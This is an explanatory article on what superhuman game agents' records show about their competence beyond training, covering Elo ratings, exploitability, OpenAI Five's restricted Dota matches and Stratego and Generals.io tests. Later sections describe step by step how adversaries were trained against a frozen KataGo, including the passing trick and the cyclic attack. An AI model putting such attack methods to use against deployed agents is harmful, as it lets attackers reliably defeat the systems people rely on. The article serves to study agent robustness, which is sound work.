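# What narrow superhuman performance tells us about competence outside the training setting

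## What "superhuman" means and what lies outside the training setting

In artificial intelligence (AI), superhuman performance means doing a stated task better than the best humans under stated conditions. Board games such as Go are the clearest cases because the rules are explicit and nobody disputes who won. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays well above the level of the strongest professional. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even though that opponent plays Go badly. A novice on the research team defeated the opponent, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after playing over 2,300 games in a month on a public server.

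A program can be stronger than every human and still lose to a player whom a beginner beats. The evidence for the strength of KataGo, a Go program, comes from games against opponents who try to play well. The weak player wins by steering the game into positions that such opponents almost never produce. The important factor is the training setting, which consists of the rules, opponents, interface and situations an agent met while it learned. KataGo is a narrow agent, meaning a system trained for one game or one small family of tasks.

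### How a game agent chooses and learns its moves

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It is built around a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning from that position, called the value.

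The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Starting from the current position, it follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there, and the process repeats from the current position. The network's two outputs keep the search manageable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy controls the breadth of the search and the value controls its depth, since the program can stop at a position and use the estimate instead of playing the game out. A Go program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before each move.

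Training needs no human games. The network begins with random settings, and the program plays against copies of itself, which is called self-play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how new games enter a queue as old ones drop out, and how the training procedure adjusts the network so that its policy moves closer to the moves played and its value closer to the actual results. Search improves on the moves the network suggests on its own, so training on the resulting games tends to make each batch slightly better than the last. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours of this training. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 6,500 years to play that many.

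But in all those games the opponent was some version of KataGo. Even the search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own policy. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent trained against the current version of itself can overfit. It becomes good at the games it tends to produce, but may stay poor at other legal games.

### What a rating measures

The usual yardstick of strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

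$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points. Winning four games in five corresponds to a lead of about 240. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts a chess beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at around 1600 and a professional at around 2400. Across each of these 800-point gaps, the stronger player has an expected score of 0.99.

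Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 visits per move, on a scale where the top human then stood at 3845. By the Elo formula, KataGo would be expected to win about 98 games in 100 against that player. They started with another program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, then linked it to KataGo using results between programs and extrapolations over the amount of search, rather than matches between KataGo and the top human. They acknowledge that this assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by the sum of the two leads.

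A rating is also purely relative. Adding the same constant to every player's rating changes no predictions, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out. That study could set zero at perfect play because a perfect player exists for small boards of the game it used. No such player is available for full-size Go, so a rating of 4500 places KataGo far above people but doesn't measure how far it is from perfect play.

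The more serious limit is that a rating averages over the opponents a player has met. After each game, the system subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score and adds a fixed multiple of the difference to the player's rating. With a multiple of 20, a player rated 200 points above the opponent (expected score 0.76) gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true winning chances do not fit a single scale, at least two match schedules make the same players' ratings settle at different values.

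Hamilton and colleagues' proof uses schedules in which some pairs of players never meet, as can happen in Go. The adversary is a weak player trained only to beat one fixed victim, KataGo. If it plays only KataGo, its 97 per cent score earns it a rating some 600 points above KataGo's, and therefore far above every human's. If the same adversary plays only members of the public, it gets a beginner's rating, which is roughly what happened on the server. This is non-transitivity, a pattern in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, and one rating per player cannot describe it. The problem is not visible in the ratings themselves, since they also proved that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one resting point.

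Such cycles also occur without trained adversaries. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. Elo can mislead even when the order of players is clear. In one example from that paper, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Based on the first two pairings alone, the Elo formula gives A only about a 57 per cent chance of beating C.

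### Average case and worst case

A rating is a measure of average-case performance: how well an agent does over some mix of opponents and situations. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least. Game theorists measure the latter by exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against an agent beyond the value of the game under perfect play. In symbols, if $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of agent $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $v$ is the result that perfect play by both sides would give, then

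$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Average-case performance replaces the minimum with a weighted average of $u(\pi,\sigma)$ over the opponents actually met.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can score well against a population and still be easy to exploit. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, perfect play averages 0. A player who always chooses rock averages +0.4 a game against a population that chooses scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each. But an opponent who always chooses paper beats this player every game, so the player's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. The player's record against the population would not reveal this.

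Self-play trains an agent against an opponent that is trying to beat it, which helps to close this gap but does not guarantee that it closes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and Wang and colleagues observe that ordinary self-play tends to find the easy exploits and so to protect the agent from them. But the proofs do not carry over to real training runs on Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to compute an agent's exploitability exactly. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. For Go agents that bound is high, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the three defences tested withstood newly trained adversaries.

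Which measure matters depends on how the system is used. For a practice partner, the average is the relevant measure, and KataGo's many users were not harmed by a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in the years before they found it. But a good average offers little reassurance when someone can search for a failure and then repeat it at will.

### Three ways of leaving the training setting

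Outside its training setting, an agent can face new opponents under the same rules, an altered game (with a changed rule, layout or appearance), or a different task. All three are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, but a failure means something different in each case.

A loss to a new opponent counts directly against the claim of mastery, because the rules of Go don't restrict who the opponent is, and a perfect player would beat odd opponents as well as good ones. A failure in an altered game doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that the skill depended on details a person might have thought incidental. People also do worse when conditions change, so the drop in a program's score means little without a human score under the same alteration. Failure at a different task is evidence only against the belief that the skill was a sign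 of wider ability.

What lies outside the training setting depends on the training record, and is hard to judge by intuition. A 13 by 13 Go board would be an altered game for an agent trained only at full size. But KataGo's default training uses every board size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with only 35 per cent of games on the full board, and it also varies the rules and gives handicaps. The smaller board is therefore within KataGo's training setting, while a strange opponent on the standard board is outside it. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for video games. A new map usually keeps the controls and rules, while a new mode within the same title can change the rewards or the opponents. Testing the broader change requires holding out an entire game from training. Even then, the survey cautions, success may come from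 shared skills such as navigation, without any reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

The same survey distinguishes a training procedure that works for several games from an agent that can play several games. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same training procedure, but each game had its own agent, trained from scratch. Its success in all three games therefore doesn't show transfer between tasks, and the chess agent's victories are no evidence that it could play Go.

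### Skill and generality

Generality is the breadth of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a system can do or quickly learn. Skill at one task is a different property, and the two come apart more easily in machines than in people. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it at a high level must have acquired the skill over a lifetime by using a general ability to learn, and the same ability could have gone into many other skills. The skill is therefore good evidence of the ability. A chess program may have reached the same level by another route, through knowledge that its developers built in or through a quantity of practice no human could get, and Chollet argues that with enough of either one can "buy" almost any level of skill without the general ability behind it. He concludes that no single task demonstrates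 intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. (Formal measures of generality, including his own, try to make that exception precise.)

Chollet's argument seems right, but it only removes a reason to believe that a game champion is generally able, and doesn't show that a highly skilled system must lack generality. Chollet also accepts that skill is exactly the right thing to measure when the task as specified is all that anyone wants done.

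Nevertheless, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes, people who hear that an AI system has performed some task credit it with the general competence that a person performing the task would have. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring broader competence from narrow performance a "fallacy of composition" and argues that human-like presentation makes people more likely to commit it.

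Experiments support much of this, though they concern language models rather than game programs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate the scores of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the human and AI partners for accuracy on each topic. Participants still expected the AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics far more than a person's, even when they saw the true scores after every round.

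*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested what people infer from a single success or failure by an AI, using 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants raised their expectations more after seeing it solve a problem that was hard for humans than after seeing it solve an easy one, which would be sensible with a human pupil. In another experiment, participants delegated two kinds of task. Humans did better on one (78 per cent against the AI's 66), and the AI did better on the other (66 per cent against 23). After 60 decisions with feedback, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a conversational manner, compared with 15 per cent when it was presented as a black box. The groups were small, with fewer than 60 people each, but the result is consistent with the suspicion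 that people are more likely to judge an AI as they would a person when it seems human.

People do not generalise without limit, however. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations across 79 tasks after seeing a model succeed or fail. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, these data show that people generalise from a result in mathematics to physics but not to literature. This is a reasonable way to predict what a person can do, but it can mislead when applied to language models. Vafa and colleagues found that when the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

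## Match records: wins under restricted rules and losses in open play

Most claims that a program plays better than any human rest on matches against people. A match record is direct evidence of how the program plays against those opponents, under those rules and with that interface. How far it applies to other games depends on which parts of the game the organisers left out and how hard the opponents looked for weaknesses. The video game Dota 2 is a good case for studying both, because OpenAI tested its agents there in public from 2017 to 2019, under rules that gradually moved closer to the full game.

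In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Players earn gold from creeps, small computer-controlled soldiers that march constantly towards each base, and spend it on items. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their agent chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical moment, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go.

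### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first agent played a much smaller game, with one hero on each side. In August 2017 it beat the professional player Dendi in a best-of-three match at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot had gone undefeated that week against many top professionals, including SumaiL, the leading one-against-one player. OpenAI described the rules as standard for one-against-one tournaments, but that format removes most of what makes Dota difficult. Dot Esports reported that both sides in the exhibition matches played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and fought only in the middle lane.

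At the same championship, OpenAI let the public try to beat the bot by any means. People played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three tricks that worked. Some players attacked the bot's creeps as they appeared, so that the creeps chased them, and repeated this until dozens were following them around the map. Without its creeps, the bot eventually lost its tower. Other players bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start of the game, got a quick first kill, and then needed only one more to win. Several highly ranked players killed the bot at the very beginning with Shadow Fiend's attack, which took a lot of skill.

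The professionals were much better players than most of that crowd, but they had probably played as they would against a person, while the crowd looked for anything that would confuse a machine. OpenAI's explanation was that the bot could still be confused in situations very different from those it had seen.

### How the restrictions changed

In June 2018 OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, which played the team version of Dota. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. OpenAI trained the network entirely by self-play from random settings, and unlike KataGo it did not search ahead before acting. At first it could play only a reduced version of the game in which both teams had to use the same five heroes. The rules also excluded wards (objects that reveal part of the map), invisibility, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams normally compete to kill. OpenAI lifted these limits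 in July and lifted others later.

| Date | Heroes | Couriers (units that deliver items) | Other exclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The same five on both teams | One per hero, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, some items, summoned units and illusions | Began to beat amateur teams |
| 5 August 2018 | Pool of 18 | One per hero, invulnerable | Some items, an ability called Scan, summoned units and illusions | Won two games against very strong players, lost one |
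| Late August 2018 | Line-ups chosen by a third party | One per team, which enemies could kill | Some items, summoned units and illusions | Lost both games against professionals |
| April 2019 | 17 of the game's 117 | One per team, which enemies could kill | Items that let a player control several units | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

The table leaves out some help that OpenAI Five received throughout. Hand-written rules, rather than the network, controlled the courier, decided the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, and chose which items to hold in reserve. The agent also received the state of the game all at once as lists of numbers, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information. Berner and colleagues don't believe that this biased the comparison with humans much, but they relied on judgement because they considered it infeasible to train the agent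 on screen images. They measured the final version's average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical human reacting to something they see. An earlier version had reacted in 80 milliseconds, and OpenAI saw no change in its play after slowing it to 200.

### The defeats of August 2018

On 5 August, OpenAI Five played a team whose members ranked in the top 0.05 per cent of players, four of them with professional experience. Five picked its own heroes in the first two games. The network could estimate its chance of winning from any position, so the researchers had it evaluate the opening frame for each of 11 million possible match-ups and searched for the best picks. OpenAI (2018) reports that Five's estimated chances of winning after selection were 95 and 76 per cent, and that it won both games in under 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately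 chose a bad line-up for Five. Its estimated chance of winning was 2.9 per cent, and it lost.

This was the same agent against the same opponents on the same day, so the choice of heroes clearly mattered. The loss does not clearly show a flaw in how Five played. The network had learned its estimates from games against itself, so 2.9 per cent was roughly the chance of winning with those heroes if both teams played like Five. The audience had chosen a weak line-up, and a human team might have lost with it too. Finding out whether the line-up or Five's play was to blame would have required giving the same heroes to professionals.

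Later that month, Five lost both of its games at The International, the first to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and the second to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. The opponents were much stronger than in the earlier wins, a third party now chose the line-ups, and each team now had a single courier that could die.

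The courier mattered because the old rule had shaped the way Five played. With five invulnerable couriers constantly bringing healing items, its heroes could keep attacking when a normal team would have had to retreat. Five had trained under the new rule for only six days before the post. OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the losses, and thought Five needed more training and some bug fixes. Two games in which three conditions changed at once cannot settle the question. OpenAI later trained the agent with eight times as much computation, and the new version won 99.9 per cent of games against the one from The International, which gives OpenAI's view some support. However, OpenAI pointed out that these games favoured the new version because they used a newer edition of Dota that the older agent had never trained on.

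### The world champions and the public

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. OG had prepared specifically for Five. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the team opened with an unorthodox line-up to exploit weaknesses it thought Five had, such as trouble with early ambushes. The plan worked at first, but Five consistently won the larger fights later on. OpenAI (2019) called this the first time an AI had beaten professional video-game players in a live broadcast, since AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, had also beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match.

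The agent could also play alongside humans, although in training copies of itself had controlled every hero. OpenAI had assumed that playing with humans would need special training and was surprised by how well it worked. The evidence is mostly the impressions of testers, who reported feeling supported by their artificial teammates, but the skill did carry over to a situation outside the training setting.

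Two games against one team were too few to show whether Five had weaknesses like those of the 2017 bot. OpenAI let anyone play against Five online from 18 to 21 April, in an event called the Arena, partly to find out whether people could reliably exploit it. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that Five won 99.4 per cent of them.

OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent win rate counts every abandoned game as a win for Five, which never abandoned games itself. Humans abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Without those, Five won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0 per cent. The lower figure probably understates Five's strength, since people mostly quit when they were losing. But some players left straight after an unfavourable choice of heroes, before the main game began, and a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Those games provide almost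 no evidence of how Five would have played.

The average also doesn't show that the 42 human wins went to just 29 teams. If humans had the same 0.58 per cent chance of winning every game (42 in 7,257), and teams had played similar numbers of games, nearly every win would have gone to a different team. So either some teams played far more games than others, or some were far more likely to win. A long winning streak would point to the second explanation. At 0.58 per cent a game, the chance of winning a given run of ten is about 4 in $10^{23}$, so a team that managed it would almost certainly have found something that the others had not.

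Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that players had worked together to catalogue Five's weaknesses and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots (Clayton, *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*). This was an improvement on 2017, when players found several tricks in far fewer games. But the search lasted only four days, under the same restrictions on heroes and items.

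Even under those restrictions, an agent much stronger than Five was possible. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Rerun learned through self-play and was not trained to beat Five in particular. After about two months, it was winning over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had lost about one completed game in a hundred to the public. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the two sides of the map are about equal, Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96, where the maximum is 1.

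### What a run of wins can rule out

Suppose that an agent loses each game with probability *p*, whatever happened in the games before. The chance that it plays *n* games without losing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest loss rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

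The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 games without a loss, the 95 per cent upper limit on the loss rate is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 games it is about 0.3 per cent.

The approximation slightly overstates the upper limit on the loss rate when there are few games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that won all 13 of its rated games against an older bot called Human.exe. The approximation gives an upper limit of 23 per cent on its loss rate. The exact formula gives 21 per cent, which matches their reported lower limit of 79 per cent on its win rate.

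The calculation assumes that future games will involve similar opponents and conditions to past ones. If one player in 10,000 knows a trick that always beats an agent, and players have no other way to win, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of winning all of 1,000 games against randomly chosen players. The limit of 0.3 per cent calculated from that perfect record would be correct for that population, but if somebody published the trick, the agent could start losing every game. KataGo had a record of this kind until Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against it.

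The famous matches are often too short for their scores alone to establish much. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. One loss in five is compatible, at the same 95 per cent level, with a true loss rate as high as 66 per cent, so the score by itself does not quite show that AlphaGo was the better player.

AlphaGo's style of play also impressed people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, and he credits the move with helping to win the game. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo could find strong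 moves outside human convention, but this ability did not make it unbeatable, as it lost two games later.

### Longer tests against the best players

Two later projects tested their agents more thoroughly. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid, see only what is next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Straka and colleagues put their agent on the game's public one-on-one ladder for two months in spring 2026. It played by the standard rules at the normal pace of one action every half-second, and its network did not change during the test. It won 946 of 1,147 games, or 82.5 per cent, and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

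The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. Against shimatetsu, who shared the highest rating any human reached during the test, it won 32 and lost 18. Both totals include some games played after the two months. These records are stronger evidence of superhuman play than a single showpiece match would be, but the shimatetsu record supports the claim only narrowly, since the lower limit on the agent's win rate against him was 51 per cent.

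Mithraaaa had 256 games to learn the habits of an agent that never changed. If either player had found a reliable way to beat it, the agent should have done worse against that player in later games. But in the 15 games after the two-month test, it won 5 of 7 against Mithraaaa and 7 of 8 against shimatetsu. This is mildly reassuring, but it was not an organised search for weaknesses, and the researchers don't report training an adversary against the agent. A modest weakness would also be hard to notice because the best human already wins a quarter of the time.

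The board game Stratego has provided a more deliberate test. Each player has 40 pieces whose types are hidden from the opponent, and tries to capture the other side's flag. DeepMind's agent DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in 2022. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had already left the site. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a bot, so they had no reason to look for a bot's weaknesses. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed and that repeating a successful trick could work.

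Sokota and colleagues had some interest in playing down DeepNash's result because they had built a rival agent, but DeepNash's later record supports them. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it. Sokota's team asked DeepMind for a match between the two agents, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

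Ataraxos's developers arranged 20 games between their agent and Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and has ranked first for more than 600 weeks. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 games against it.

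This is much better evidence than DeepNash's record on Gravon, because a leading expert had the time, the knowledge and at least some incentive to find a weakness. Still, the sample is small, and one loss in 20 games is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 22 per cent against Niemeijer. He also played the agent at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He lost the first series, against a version without search, by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which set up its pieces by the same method, and lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. What he had learned in the first series evidently did not make up for the stronger play.

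But Niemeijer is one person, and the paper reports no tests against a program trained to beat Ataraxos. Such a test would be useful because of how Ataraxos searches. Before each move, it simulates games in which its own network plays both sides, and a penalty keeps the chosen move reasonably close to what the network would have played without the simulations. When the researchers removed this penalty, the agent's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, far below the 2095 that the network achieved with no search. They explain that the search had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. The penalty prevented the worst of this, and testing against a trained adversary could show how much of it remains.

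### Were the restrictions a fair way to do research?

OpenAI treated the restrictions on Dota as stages in building a complicated system. Berner and colleagues describe starting with a simple version and adding pieces over time as ordinary engineering practice. They also developed a technique called surgery for transferring a trained network to a changed game or a larger design without losing its skill. They roughly estimate that restarting training after each of some twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

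How much the restrictions matter depends on the purpose of the research. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, written just after the 2017 match, Irpan (2017) distinguishes two reasons for building game-playing agents. One is to prove that a computer can beat humans at the game, and the other is to develop new machine learning methods. A restriction does little harm to the second aim, because a method can be useful even if it has only been tried on part of the game. But it limits what a win proves about whether a computer can beat humans at the game.

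Critics mostly objected to the restricted rules. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) objected that the 2017 wins came under "very limited circumstances" that real competitions do not share. People who watched the matches in early August 2018 complained that the extra couriers made the games feel unlike real Dota. OpenAI agreed and changed the courier rule within two weeks, even though it expected the agent to get worse for a while.

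The developers turned out to be right on several of these points. Many commenters had expected wards and Roshan to take another year, but OpenAI added them within weeks. The agent that beat OG played with both, and with a single vulnerable courier, so Five could succeed in a game that included these features, which the June 2018 version had left out.

Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, and OpenAI expected adding more to be just as easy. After The International, it spent several weeks training with up to 25. Five reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match against OG. OpenAI went back to a smaller pool, dropped one more hero whose abilities had changed in a game update, and retired Five from competition with 17. It believed the problem could be solved but had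 not yet found the cause.

Five's wins came in games limited to 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. That is about a seventh of the heroes but a far smaller share of the game, because Dota is played with combinations of heroes, and the abilities of one can change the value of another. Two teams can choose different heroes from a pool of 17 in about 4.9 million ways, and from the full 117 in about 22 million billion, so the restricted pool allowed roughly one in 4.6 billion of the full game's match-ups. Many of the others would no doubt have been similar enough for Five's skills to carry over, but the experiment with 25 heroes suggests that it would have needed much more training to play them at the level it showed against OG.

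## Opponents trained to find a superhuman agent's weaknesses

Niemeijer and the Dota crowds looked for weaknesses by hand. A more thorough method is to train an adversary, also called an adversarial policy, against one fixed victim. Gleave and colleagues tried this in 2020 on simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple contests through self-play. Those victims performed below human level, so they might have failed only because they were not very good yet. KataGo was a better test. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

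### What an adversary's win rate measures

Any adversary $\sigma'$ that somebody has actually trained puts a floor under the victim's exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well as $\sigma'$. With $v$ again standing for the result of perfect play, and $u(\pi,\sigma')$ for the victim's average result against the adversary:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;\geq\; v - u(\pi,\sigma')$$

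Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so that $v = 0$. If the adversary wins a share $w$ of its games, the victim averages $1 - 2w$, so its exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. A 97 per cent win rate therefore puts exploitability at 0.94 or more, out of a maximum of 1, and a 72 per cent win rate puts it at 0.44 or more. At 50 per cent or less, the bound adds no information because exploitability is never negative.

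A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the adversary's training may have got stuck. Tseng and colleagues later ran nine rounds of strengthening a victim and then training a new adversary against it. In three rounds the new adversary did rather badly, and anyone who stopped there might have called those victims robust. The adversary from the last round beat all three victims, even when they searched deeply.

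Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, approximate best response, in *Approximate exploitability*. Wang and colleagues report that it beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 90 per cent of games when the replica did no search and in 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and was possibly superhuman, so it remained uncertain whether a program far above every human would also lose. Both methods need a lot of compute because they combine training with tree search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs less compute and searches for situations in which an agent fails instead of training an adversary.

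### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues call their procedure victim-play. The adversary plays complete games against a copy of KataGo that no longer learns. The adversary's network then learns only from the positions where the adversary was to move. Self-play trains a network on both sides' moves, but doing that here would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The researchers started the adversary's network from random weights. A copy of KataGo's network would have been quicker to train, but they wanted to model an attacker with "gray-box" access, who can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. A random start also makes training more likely to produce an odd player rather than a slightly stronger ordinary one.

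The search before each move also has to change. In self-play, KataGo can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy, but an adversary that did this would be planning for an opponent as bad as itself. So the adversary uses its own network on its own turns in the search tree and draws a move from the victim network's policy on the victim's turns.

This shortcut treats the victim as if it moved without searching. A more faithful version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. The researchers trained with the shortcut, and the more faithful version did no better in tests against victims with up to 128 visits.

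An adversary that starts as a random network almost never beats KataGo, so it would have almost no wins to learn from. But KataGo's network also predicts details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, so an adversary built the same way learns something even from a heavy defeat. The researchers also raised the difficulty in stages. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary began against an early one. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, the researchers moved it on to a later network. Once it reached the latest one, they gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

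### The passing trick and the cyclic attack

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass consecutively. The first adversary secured one corner and left some stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. A human would consider those stones dead. KataGo passed, and the adversary then ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, KataGo lost because those stones prevented it from claiming the territory around them.

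This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It trained for 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13 per cent of what KataGo's training had used. The passing trick exploits a fairly minor weakness. People playing an ordinary game would agree to remove the dead stones, though passing was a real mistake under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo had trained under and was playing by. The researchers fixed it with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played.

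They repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, and the new adversary found the cyclic attack. The attack depends on liberties, the empty points next to a group of connected stones. A group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. The adversary makes a small, safe group in an area that KataGo dominates and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills in the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo has plenty of chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

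With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the level of any human, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to this adversary. The hand-written passing rule made little difference. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 82 per cent of games with a million visits per move and 72 per cent with ten million. These two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, while the adversary used 600 visits per move.

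Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo's network. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training took more computation, which lowers the share to 10 per cent. On either estimate, only a well-funded attacker could have found the attack this way.

### Other programs and human attackers

Once the adversary had learned to exploit the weakness, however, it needed no further training to win some games against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

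These percentages are small, but the adversary is a beginner by ordinary standards, and the Elo formula predicts that it would almost never win. One of the researchers compared it with human players in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. A player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245, which is in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than that human, and the adversary also loses to weak amateurs.

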